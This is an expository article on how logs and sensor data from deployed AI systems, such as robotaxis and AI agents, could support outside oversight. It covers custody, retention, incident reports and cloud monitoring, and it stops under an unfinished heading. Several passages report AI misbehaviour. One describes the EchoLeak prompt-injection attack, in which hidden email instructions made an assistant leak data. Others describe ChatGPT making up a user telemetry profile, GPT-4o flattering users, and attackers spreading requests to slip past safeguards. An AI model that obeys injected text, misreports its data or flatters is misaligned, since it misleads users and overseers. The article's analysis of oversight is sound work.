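# Sensor and log data from deployed AI systems as a means of oversight or control

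## What deployed AI systems record and where the records go

Sensor exhaust is the data that a deployed AI system produces as a by-product of operating. A driverless car records video, laser scans and braking data, and a chatbot stores conversations and timing figures. The car's video can be kept after the trip, and whoever holds it can use it to work out why the car hit something or to find out who was standing on the corner.

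The term adapts "data exhaust", the trail people leave when they use websites, banks and phones, such as cookies, clickstreams and log files. When a customer withdraws money, the bank needs the amount and the account. Whether the customer used a cash machine or a branch counter is exhaust, though firms have found many uses for such data. Data exhaust comes from users, who chose to use the service, but a car's cameras also record pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who have no dealings with the operator (the organisation that runs the system) and may never have heard of it.

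### Telemetry, activity logs and access logs

Telemetry consists of measurements that a system automatically sends to its operator or developer, such as battery temperature, response times and error counts. An activity log is a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and produced. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes such logs for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It defines the log as holding "certain inputs and outputs", so an operator can record everything or only the actions above some level of importance. An access log records who searched or read the stored data, when, and for what stated reason. It can help show whether an employee or police officer misused the data, even when the AI system worked correctly.

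Most records are hard to sort by subject because they describe both the system's behaviour and the people around it. A camera frame of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb is evidence about the car's reaction, and it is also a photograph of the pedestrian. Investigators lose little if the face is blurred, but cutting out the person destroys the evidence. The overlap is even greater with agents. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over what people used to do themselves, information about the agents may amount to information about their users.

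Plate-reading cameras are a borderline case of data exhaust, meaning records a system produces as a by-product, because police buy the cameras for their records. But investigators are interested in very few of the cars that pass, and the records of all the others are exhaust in the ordinary sense.

### The life of a record

A driverless car first records its data on board. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the computer inside the company's robotaxis, which makes every driving decision on board and also handles logging. It processes data from 13 cameras at once, along with radar and lidar (laser ranging). The operator therefore has custody of the record first, meaning practical control over it, even though the recording is of a public street.

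An agent's records usually start on the operator's servers. Chan and colleagues point out that the operator can see all inputs and outputs by default because it runs the model, while the provider of an outside tool, such as a flight-booking site, sees only the requests that reach it. If someone downloads an open model and runs it on private hardware, only that person holds the records. An operator can also check an agent's actions as they happen and store nothing. Some cloud providers were already selling "no-logging" terms to business customers in 2024, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

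The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that cameras made by Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, send each passing vehicle's plate number, model and colour to a shared national database. Self-driving cars produce too much data to upload this way. In *AVS* (2025), a design for on-board storage, Wang, He and Shi call bulk upload over cellular networks a "non-starter" for routine operation. According to *Been There, Scanned That* (2025), a paper on compressing lidar data, the transfer happens when the car is parked. A *Software Engineer* job notice from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, mentions work at depots and sometimes inside the vehicles. Until the transfer, the only full copy may be in the car, in which case whoever has the car also has custody of the data.

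Operators make storage choices that outsiders seldom see. Wang and colleagues built a prototype that thins lidar scans to about a quarter of their original size and discards camera frames that nearly duplicate the previous one. It keeps recent data on a fast drive and moves older data to a slower one while the car is idle. Their tests suggest that the thinned scans still support accurate positioning, but they did not design the tests around crash investigation, and an investigator might need details that positioning does not. Drive Sweden, summarising press coverage, describes companies with commercial fleets that once kept every data point from a few prototypes and now have to choose what to keep.

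Operators often set no fixed limit on how long they keep the data. Waymo (2026), in its privacy policy of August 2026, does not commit to a number of days. It keeps account information, including trip history, while the account is active, and may keep certain information longer to resolve disputes, address safety concerns or improve its products. There are decent reasons to keep data for a long time. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a survey of car software, notes that operators cannot discard raw logs after each trip, because liability rules, safety investigations and model retraining all require event data. Harm from an agent can also surface long after the agent has stopped running, so Chan and colleagues expect that some logs would have to be kept after it stops.

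Access to these records is very uneven. The Texas Tribune reports that police agencies that contract with Flock can search its database "with a few keystrokes and without a warrant". A British pedestrian filmed by a robotaxi has a legal right to the data but must fill in a form to request it. Waymo asks for the precise place, date and time, and supplies about 30 seconds of blurred video.

The last step is deletion, which may never happen. Waymo's customers can request it, but the company can keep records that it must keep or has strong reasons to keep. Outsiders can rarely check that every copy has been deleted.

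### Why custody counts for more than ownership

A party can legally own data yet have little custody of it, meaning the ability to keep, read, alter, share or delete it. The City of Berkeley (2026) published recommendations on police surveillance technology that raise concerns about such a case. The document treats licence plate scans as the city's data, but the contract lets Flock transfer the agreement, along with the data, to any company that acquires Flock, without the city's consent. Flock also gets a perpetual licence to keep anonymised derivatives of the data after the contract ends. The same document recounts that police in nearby Mountain View discovered in early 2026 that Flock had switched on a "nationwide" setting, which opened their data to federal agencies. Mountain View still owned the data but had unknowingly lost control over who read it.

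A company that holds a record, such as cabin video, can also volunteer it, regardless of who owns it. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR story about two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, who were allegedly drinking in a Waymo car and firing toy guns from it. Police said that Waymo's systems detected the behaviour and that the company then disabled the car and contacted them.

### Example: a car brakes for a pedestrian

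Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard at dusk and stops just short of someone crossing the road. The composite record below combines the kinds of sensor streams and rider data that Wang and colleagues and Waymo describe with the software fields anyone would need to reconstruct the decision.

| Field | What an incident investigator could learn | What a person tracking individuals could learn |
|---|---|---|
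| Time and GPS position | Where the car was and how fast it approached the crossing | Where the rider was; over many trips, probably home and workplace |
| Outside camera frames | When the pedestrian came into view, and in what light | The pedestrian's face, clothes and companions; nearby number plates |
| Lidar and radar returns | The pedestrian's distance and speed, even in poor light | A body's outline and path, with little to identify it |
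| Object label from the driving software | Whether the software classed the shape as a person, and how late | That somebody crossed here |
| Brake command and wheel speed | The delay between detection and braking; whether the brakes responded | Almost nothing |
| Software version | Whether other cars in the fleet share the fault | Nothing |
| Cabin video | Whether the rider was hurt or interfered with the car | The rider's face, company and behaviour |
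| Trip and account number | Whom to interview as a witness | A name, a payment method and a travel history |

Investigators can answer many of their questions from the mechanical fields, which are nearly useless for tracking people. The images are the problem because they are useful for both purposes. Waymo has stated that its systems are "not designed" to identify individual people from the outside cameras. That statement covers only the driving software, and someone else with the footage could still run a face-recognition program on it.

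Investigators and trackers differ more in how long a period of data they need than in which fields they need. Wang and colleagues observe that an investigator may need only the seconds around an event to reconstruct it, and conventional crash recorders keep about that much. A tracker needs the same fields over weeks. Unfortunately, so does anyone looking for a fault that occurs once in ten thousand crossings.

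### Example: an agent sends an email

For example, an office worker asks an AI agent to find last month's sales figures and email them to a colleague, but the agent attaches the wrong spreadsheet. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has a standard list of fields for recording such a run. Most of the rows here come from its *Gen AI* page.

| Field | What an incident investigator could learn | What a person tracking individuals could learn |
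|---|---|---|
| Agent name, ID and version | Which build ran, and where else it is in use | Perhaps which team the worker belongs to |
| Model requested and model that responded | Whether a different model did the work | Nothing |
| Conversation ID | Which steps belong together | Everything the worker asked for in that session |
| System instructions | Whether the agent had a rule about attachments | The employer's internal policies |
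| Input messages | What the worker actually asked for | The worker's own words, plans and worries |
| Tool name and arguments | Which file the agent chose and which address it used | Who writes to whom, and about what |
| Tool result | Whether the file search returned the wrong document | The contents of company files |
| Output messages | Whether the agent reported success or flagged a doubt | What the worker learned, and roughly when |
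| Token counts (units of text processed) and stop reason | Whether the agent ran out of room and stopped early | How heavily the worker relies on the agent |

The overlap is much worse here than in the car, because the fields that explain the mistake (messages, arguments, results) are the same ones that expose the worker, and no equivalent of blurring a face will fix that. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain sensitive information. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captures prompts and responses to offer a way to turn the capture off, partly for privacy. If an operator turns off message and tool content, an investigator can tell from the log that the agent sent an email, but not what was in it or who received it. The email provider holds its own separate record.

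TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a company newsletter, also criticises the spec's identity fields for recording which software ran but not who authorised it to act or under what limits. A developer can fix a bug without that information, but an auditor needs it to assign responsibility for what the software did.

### How much data there is

Estimates of how much data a driverless car produces vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite 14 terabytes a day for continuous logging, while *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* gives several terabytes per driving hour, depending on the sensors. Compression greatly reduces the volume. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of moving the driving computation off the vehicle, puts the compressed stream from six cameras, a lidar and a radar at 50 to 200 megabits a second, or roughly 20 to 90 gigabytes an hour. Sending one day's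 14 terabytes at 100 megabits a second would take about 13 days. *Been There, Scanned That* estimates that storing one vehicle's data in the cloud costs more than $10,000 a month.

Flock, which runs the largest American camera network, told the Washington Post in August 2026 that it has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and records about 20 billion plate scans a month, or about 5,500 per camera per day, according to Young Americans for Liberty, a group that tracks cancelled Flock contracts. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* states that each scan includes the plate, the time, the camera's location, and the car's make, model and colour. The city stresses that Flock does not collect the driver's identity, but a plate is easy to trace to the car's registered owner, and a month of scans partly shows where the car has been.

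Public figures on data volume are scarce for AI services. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a third-party write-up of an Amazon talk, reports that the company's shopping assistant Rufus processed 3 million tokens a minute during its Prime Day sale. At about four bytes of text per token, that is about 17 gigabytes a day, not counting any added log fields. A service a thousand times busier would produce about as much text in a day as one driverless car logging everything. Cost therefore already forces car operators to discard most of their data, but a company that stores conversations or plate scans can afford to keep everything, and will collect less only if someone decides it should.

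### Three views of what to do with the records

Some people would open the records to regulators, courts, auditors, investigators, researchers and journalists independent of the operator, because an operator with sole custody of the evidence also controls the account of what happened. Others would leave the records with the operator, which understands them, can act on them fastest and has to keep them secure. A third group wants operators to collect less and delete sooner, since nobody can steal, subpoena or misuse a record that does not exist. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether the records show what went wrong, whether anyone reads them in time to prevent the next incident, how often data gathered for one purpose is used for another, who can legally demand it, and whether holding it shifts lasting control to a few firms and governments. The hardest question may be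 whether any design can give investigators the information they need without also helping others track people.

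## The case for opening the records to outside overseers

People who want outsiders to see the records usually argue first that testing has limits. A developer can test a model before release, but customers then connect it to new tools, retrain it on their own data and give it instructions the developer never saw. Chan and colleagues point out that two agents built on the same model may behave differently because each has its own tools and prompts. Developers also miss faults that were present before release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

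AI agents are also hard to supervise by ordinary means because they can take several consequential actions before a person notices the first. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares them with human agents such as employees and brokers, whom employers and clients have long controlled through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on software that acts at superhuman speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make its activity visible.

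The operator already has the records, so the better argument for opening them to outsiders is that some harms are invisible to any single operator. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that screen and hire job applicants, whose bias may become apparent only across many companies. Similarly, if pricing agents at rival firms collude, each firm's log may look normal. The evidence is in how closely the prices move together, which only someone who can combine records from several firms would see.

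Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, observe that oversight of the most advanced AI often relies on companies' own reports, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Outsiders without access to company records have to work from news stories and voluntary submissions, as the main public databases of AI incidents do. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same kind of self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. Without the vehicles' records, a database could easily list both crashes under the same technical cause, even though the problems would need different fixes.

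### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

In 2024, Chan and colleagues set out three measures for AI agents. They presented the measures as options that need more research and did not call for immediate adoption. Later proposals build on these measures.

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's outputs, such as a header on a web request or a watermark in an image. It might show only that some AI agent is involved, or point to a particular agent and its "agent card". The card could list the underlying model, its test results and past incidents, the agent's tools and permissions, and the user and companies behind it. If people reported that an agent was running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier in the transactions to the card, then ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down. Banks could also refuse agent requests that carry no identifier.

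Real-time monitoring can work without stored logs and suits clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or a cap on spending. The operator can pause a suspicious action until the user confirms it, much as banks hold suspicious payments, and can inform the authorities. But monitoring software can only catch problems it can recognise immediately, so it would probably miss bias in a hiring agent.

Activity logs cover what live checks miss. Chan and colleagues would have both the operator and the providers of outside tools keep them, because the operator's log helps explain the agent's overall behaviour while the tool provider's log gives a better view of the tool's effects. They would limit the level of detail, so that a reader might get only statistics, records without names, or records that identify people. They would also limit how many records a reader can see, from the whole collection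 down to specific records that the reader has to request and justify. To see a named user's records, an investigator might have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. Some regulators already collect identifiable data routinely. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects it on traders above a certain size to add up their holdings across brokers.

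### What an incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues describe what investigators need in much more detail. They distinguish the incident report from material that developers and operators should keep and provide on request.

The report would give the exact model and system version, harmless settings such as the random seed, the tools the agent could use and what each allowed it to do, and the parts of the activity log that remain after redaction. The much larger reserve includes every input and output of the model and of the software around it, such as filters, along with the model's written reasoning and a history of changes to the system. It also includes the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart. In severe cases, investigators might also get access to the model to rerun the incident. They would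 need to treat the written reasoning with some caution, since it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, called EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The user didn't have to do anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices describe what happened but not why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that an outsider would need the logs, the assistant's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences to tell these two faults apart and judge whether the fix was adequate.

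Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Their example is Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Agents that handle purchases or financial decisions would justify longer periods even before anything goes wrong. Thirty days is also very short for something like a biased hiring agent, which might not attract a complaint for a year. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible where a business customer has no-logging terms, and suggest that companies offer such terms only to customers who meet strict criteria.

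The broader principle behind these lists is auditability, which requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. The developer has to build logging that captures tool calls, results and the plans the agent rejected, and the business using the agent has to protect those logs and set up alerts. When agents from several companies work together, whoever coordinates them has to keep their logs linked. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. OpenAI has proposed giving the user a ledger of the agent's actions as well, so that the person most affected by a mistake could check for it without waiting for an investigator.

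### Telemetry for regulators

*OpenAI's Telemetry* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) goes further and argues for access without waiting for an incident. It suggests that AI companies give regulators a secure connection with a limited view of the data the companies already collect. This data includes logs of single events, such as a filter blocking a reply; traces, which follow one request through each step; and business figures, such as cost per request.

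The newsletter argues that regulators should want this data because it shows whether the system is healthy, whether the safeguards work in practice, and which risks the company detects in real use. The data also offers clues about the business model. A company that tracks the length of conversations might eventually try to lengthen them, especially if it sells sponsored content. The proposal should require little extra work, because companies already collect the data and regulators would not need to invent new statistics.

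Learning what a company measures is hard without its cooperation, as the newsletter's experiment shows. Its writer persuaded ChatGPT to produce what looked like a telemetry profile of the writer's use, then compared it with the conversation data that OpenAI lets users download. Most of the figures disagreed. For example, ChatGPT reported 24 active days, but the download showed 29. The writer concluded that at least some of the profile was probably made up. The download contained the raw conversations but none of OpenAI's metrics.

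A company that knows a regulator is watching a metric can stop tracking it or define it more generously. Regulators would therefore probably need some say over which metrics companies keep.

### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned this proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves, and new records overwrite the oldest when the storage is full. The recorder can store camera frames, sound clips, each motor's commanded and actual positions, and each decision with the reason for it. But all of these fields are optional, so a robot could comply while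 recording almost nothing useful.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an imaginary accident to show how investigators would use a robot's data recorder. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder contains no trace of the fall, but it shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub for the past 24 hours, that its sensors were producing bad data, and that it had been issuing spoken requests for help with the connection. Rose probably did not understand the problem. A cleaner had already told the investigators that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, which has almost certainly damaged the sensors. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and they recommend a backup mobile connection and alerts that go to a maintenance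 engineer instead of to Rose.

The recorder's data would not have revealed the disinfectant, and the witnesses could not have known about the lost connection. The proposed investigation team therefore includes independent experts, a manager from the place where the accident happened and an engineer from the manufacturer. In 2020 no public body existed to run such investigations for social robots. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident in which volunteer investigators interviewed witnesses and studied the recorder's data. Such rehearsals help improve the procedure, but they cannot show whether a manufacturer facing a lawsuit would cooperate as fully as a volunteer.

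### Reports from cloud providers

All of these proposals need someone to keep logs of the system's behaviour, and a person who runs an open model on rented computers may keep none. The cloud provider would still have billing data and basic hardware measurements. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use these to estimate whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the job has used, without reading the customer's code or data. In many cases the provider would share these records only after receiving a warrant or similar legal demand, though governments might require it to report very large training runs without waiting for such a demand.

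*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules for cloud providers modelled on those for banks, which must verify their customers and keep records of what those customers do. There are far fewer large cloud providers than banks. The paper suggests that the rules might also cover companies that use their own data centres. Otherwise, the largest AI developers could avoid the rules by owning their hardware.

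The technical side looks fairly promising. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models they had left out when building the classifier. However, they used a probe that took 10 million readings a second, far more than a provider's billing records contain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring without such extra signals cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. It also points out that if one provider turns a customer away, the customer can split the work among several others.

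In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of AI models and found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. However, that rating assumes a cooperative operator, and Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state. The existing legal thresholds that Ansari examined also count only the computing used to train a model, not the computing used to run it, and the American executive order on which Heim and colleagues based their scheme is no longer in force.

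Privacy is a serious obstacle too. Monitoring individual requests to a model reveals much more about people than monitoring a training run does. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. It also suggests that dangerous uses are unlikely to consume enough computing to stand out.

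A cloud provider's records are mainly useful for showing a regulator who is running AI on a large scale. Even with perfect reporting, they could not explain why an agent emailed the wrong file. Chan and colleagues suggest that the provider could ask customers running AI at that scale to prove that they have measures such as logging in place.

| Proposal | Who keeps the record | What it holds | Who may read it | What opens it |
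|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Operator | Which agent acted, perhaps with its model, tools and user | Websites, banks, regulators | Each interaction that carries the label |
| Real-time monitoring | Operator or tool provider | Possibly nothing after the check | Operator; authorities if it alerts them | A broken rule or unusual behaviour |
| Activity logs | Operator and tool providers | Inputs, outputs and tool use | Investigators, regulators, researchers | A justified request, or routine oversight of high-risk uses |
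| Incident reports with a reserve | Developer and operator | Versions, tools and redacted logs; full logs in reserve | Incident investigators | An incident, then a request for the reserve |
| Company telemetry | Operator | Logs, traces and metrics already in use | Regulators and auditors | Nothing; access is continuous |
| Ethical black box | The robot's recorder | Recent sensor data, movements and decisions | Accident investigation team | An accident or near miss |
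| Cloud reporting | Cloud provider | Customer's identity, type of work, computing used | Regulators | A legal demand, or a job above a set size |

Opening the records only after an incident exposes fewer people, but by then a robot may have overwritten them, or a company may have deleted them under its 30-day rule. Continuous access avoids this and lets regulators compare companies. However, it exposes many people who had nothing to do with any incident, unless the company first reduces the data to statistics.

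### What a complete log can leave out

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that overseers who get every log they ask for may still be unable to answer the question that matters. In Janssen's example, an organisation has two AI agents. Agent A is allowed to read files in a "deal room", which holds confidential information that could move share prices. Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk, but information from the deal room must not reach the traders.

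A bare log, in Janssen's sense, records which action took place, when, and whether the agent had permission. The left-hand column shows what such a log might look like for this case.

| Bare log | What the investigator still needs to know |
|---|---|
| 10:02, agent A read a file, permitted | Whether the file contained inside information |
| 10:07, agent B sent a message, permitted | Whether the recipient was someone who must not receive it |
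| No entry | Whether anything in the message came from the file |

The log is accurate and lists every action, yet the investigator cannot tell whether anyone broke the rule. Recording more actions in the same way would not help, and neither would a tamper-evident log, which can only show that nobody altered the entries. Janssen concludes that a record must also contain labels that connect events to legal categories, such as "inside information", and the relevant links between events, such as the fact that one text came from another. Investigators face the same problem when they ask whether a person could have stopped an agent, because a bare log shows that the agent acted but not whether anyone had the authority and the time to step in.

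The objection applies only to yes-or-no questions about particular events. Investigators might still answer statistical questions, such as whether a hiring agent favours men, from a large number of fairly simple records. The objection is also untested. Janssen has planned an experiment but has not reported results. One panel of experts would get bare logs, a second would also get the links between events, and a third would get the logs, links and labels. If the first panel did as well as the third, the objection would fail.

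Supporters of open records can reply that they are asking for much more than a bare log, since the logs Ezell and colleagues describe include the full text of what each agent read and wrote. The investigator has a strong case if agent B's message quotes the file, but if it merely advises the traders to sell, the text alone can only raise a suspicion, because the agent might have reached the same view from public news.

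Organisations can narrow this gap by labelling files and recipients in advance and having the software track where each piece of text came from. Janssen acknowledges that the software can still lose track when an agent summarises a document or a person carries information from one screen to another. The labels can also be wrong, and an operator that applies its own labels can choose convenient ones. Regulators therefore have reason to decide beforehand what they must be able to learn from a log.

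Investigators can also use evidence outside the log. In Rose's case, they learned about the disinfectant by talking to the cleaner. Janssen's argument is a good one against treating access to a log as sufficient oversight, but it also suggests that overseers need more than logs, including system documentation and the power to question staff, which makes the proposal more expensive and more intrusive. Labels that help an investigator find every message containing medical or financial information would also help anyone else with access find them.

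## The case for leaving the records with the operator

Companies that hold these records rarely argue that outsiders should see none of them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and self-driving companies in the US, told the road safety regulator in May that its members "are not opposed to data collection generally". They want fewer reports on narrower terms. AI developers also accept that misuse needs monitoring, though their business customers have disagreed with them about who should store the conversations.

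The main arguments from operators and their customers are that only the operator can interpret raw records, that the records contain trade secrets, that a central store attracts thieves, that customers were promised confidentiality, and that forced disclosure would lead companies to record less.

### What the carmakers asked for

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Its order covers self-driving vehicles and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. A company must report a serious crash, such as one in which someone went to hospital or an airbag opened, within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must also file monthly reports covering many minor crashes of self-driving vehicles.

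The Alliance asked for four changes. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published later that month, the regulator turned down all of them.

| Request | The Alliance's reason | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| End reports on Level 2 systems | The driver is in control, and recall powers and consumer complaints already cover faults | The reports have informed numerous investigations |
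| Exclude minor damage | Even a small bump can cost over $1,000 on a car full of sensors | The order already filters out many cases where another vehicle hit a stationary car |
| Count only systems that were on in the last 5 seconds | This would match the rule used in Europe | 30 seconds allows for the handover to the driver and for confusion about who is driving |
| Allow five business days instead of five calendar days | None given | Companies can file early and send updates later |

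The third request would have mattered most to investigators. Suppose a driver sees the car steering towards a barrier, grabs the wheel six seconds before impact and still hits the barrier. Under the Alliance's proposed rule, the company would not have to report the crash, even though the system may have caused it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained mainly about the work of reporting. Carmakers have to check every crash they hear about to see whether they must report it, and more of their cars have Level 2 systems each year. NHTSA assumes two hours per report and expects about 110 companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on 9,574 reports and updates, or roughly 175 hours per company. In its comments on the original order, the Alliance (2021) estimated that a first report took eight hours. If every report and update took that long, the average company would spend about 700 hours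 a year, a third of one employee's time. That leaves out time spent checking crashes that turn out not to qualify, but it still looks small for a carmaker.

The Alliance would support a national data repository if it replaced separate state and local reporting. It also argued that such a broad scheme should go through formal rulemaking, which NHTSA is now planning.

### Whether outsiders can interpret the records

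The Alliance argues that crash reports mislead people who read them without context. A carmaker with 50 reported crashes may be safer than one with 10 if its cars drove a hundred times as far, and the reports do not include mileage. In 2021 the Alliance added that companies could not verify a crash within the one day the order then allowed. It also warned that a report might attribute a crash to a carmaker's system when another firm had modified or replaced it.

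NHTSA largely agrees about the comparisons. It describes the order as an early warning system that was not designed to rank technologies. It has also dropped the one-day deadline. But it wants reports of alleged crashes before anyone has verified them, because the evidence is still fresh then, and it can ask for mileage if it opens an investigation.

The companies have most of the missing context. If mileage would make the reports fairer, companies could publish it, so the missing context is a reason to disclose more. Outsiders do need the operator's engineers to explain what a field means or why a sensor dropped out, but engineers can help without being the only people to see the data, as on the investigation team that Winfield and colleagues proposed.

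### Trade secrets

A detailed log from a self-driving car can show competitors how its software reacts, where it performs poorly and when the company changed it. The Alliance predicted in 2021 that companies would ask to keep most crash reports confidential. NHTSA allows companies to claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

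Consumer Reports (2026) supports the order but objects to these redactions, because the written account can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. Without the software version, nobody outside NHTSA can check whether one software update caused a series of crashes. NHTSA sees the full report, but it says federal law prevents it from passing confidential material to anyone else, even state governments.

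Trade secrecy is a decent reason to keep some fields in the records from competitors, but a poor one to keep them from a regulator that is legally bound to protect them. The secrecy also hinders independent research.

In the AI industry, it is the customers who worry that the operator will learn their secrets. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that some executives fear that AI developers will learn how their businesses work and then compete with them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in July 2026 that, on top of the money they pay for AI, companies give up the proprietary knowledge they have to reveal to make it useful. Microsoft sells its own AI services, so it had a commercial interest in the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they do not train models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees.

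### Zero data retention

A bank or law firm that builds an AI model into its own software sends the developer whatever the task involves, including client files. Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep the prompts or replies after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that many customers handle health data, financial records and unpublished research, and have their own legal obligations and promises to keep. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, makes a similar case for ordinary users, comparing their conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer.

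Customers have to apply for zero retention. Otherwise, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Cloud companies have had similar rules. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer, describes a 30-day retention limit for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, with the data stored where OpenAI cannot access it.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require that conversations with its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, be retained for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention for its other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless alone. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default.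 A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example when software flags a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Many customers were angry. A consultant who advises companies on AI told Forlini of an "almost allergic reaction", and CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* describes reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 newsletter article, the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside evaluator, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the rule would have left Anthropic with a copy of the secret questions.

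Both companies then proposed leaving the records with the customer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which scans stored conversations for patterns and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, designed with more than 100 companies, that sends warnings to the customer's staff. Wells Fargo, one of the banks involved, stressed that the logs would stay in its own environment under its own encryption keys.

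The main arrangements for business customers in late 2026 were as follows.

| Arrangement | Who keeps prompts and replies | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nobody at OpenAI | Images flagged as possible child abuse; OpenAI can withdraw the option for particular models and customers |
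| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The customer | As above; OpenAI also receives the type and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic, zero data retention (most models) | Nobody at Anthropic | Flagged sessions, legal duties |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | Anthropic or the cloud provider, 30 days | Longer for flagged content or legal duties |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, 30 days | Only features that the arrangement covers |

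Developers' own exceptions to confidentiality weaken the claim that it rules out outside access. Anthropic can keep a flagged session from its coding tool for up to two years, even under zero retention. OpenAI can retain and read a customer's flagged content if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. If a developer can break confidentiality to enforce its own rules, it is hard to see why a regulator with a court's approval never could. The developers' exceptions are narrow, and a regulator's access could likewise be limited to one customer, one type of problem and a fixed period.

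The promise also covers only the people who received it. A bank may have negotiated zero retention, but a job applicant rejected by its AI agent was not part of that deal and might need the log to prove discrimination. Pedestrians filmed by a robotaxi were not promised anything either.

### Theft

A company that stores everyone's conversations or journeys in one place becomes a target for thieves. This is a good argument against sending regulators a full copy of the data, which would also need protecting. But it applies just as well to the operator's own store, which operators do not usually offer to delete.

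Stored records also help to catch people using stolen accounts. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse of its models involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for unusual behaviour over time. Leaving the logs with each customer is a reasonable compromise, since an attacker would have to break into many stores instead of one. However, according to the newsletter article, the developer's software still has to unlock the data to scan it, and neither company had published an independent audit of its design at the time.

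The compromise makes some kinds of oversight harder too. Anyone looking for bias across many companies' hiring agents would have to approach each company separately. Under Anthropic's system, the warnings also go first to the customer's own staff. That works well if an outsider has stolen a password, but less well if the customer is misusing the model.

### Whether disclosure discourages recording

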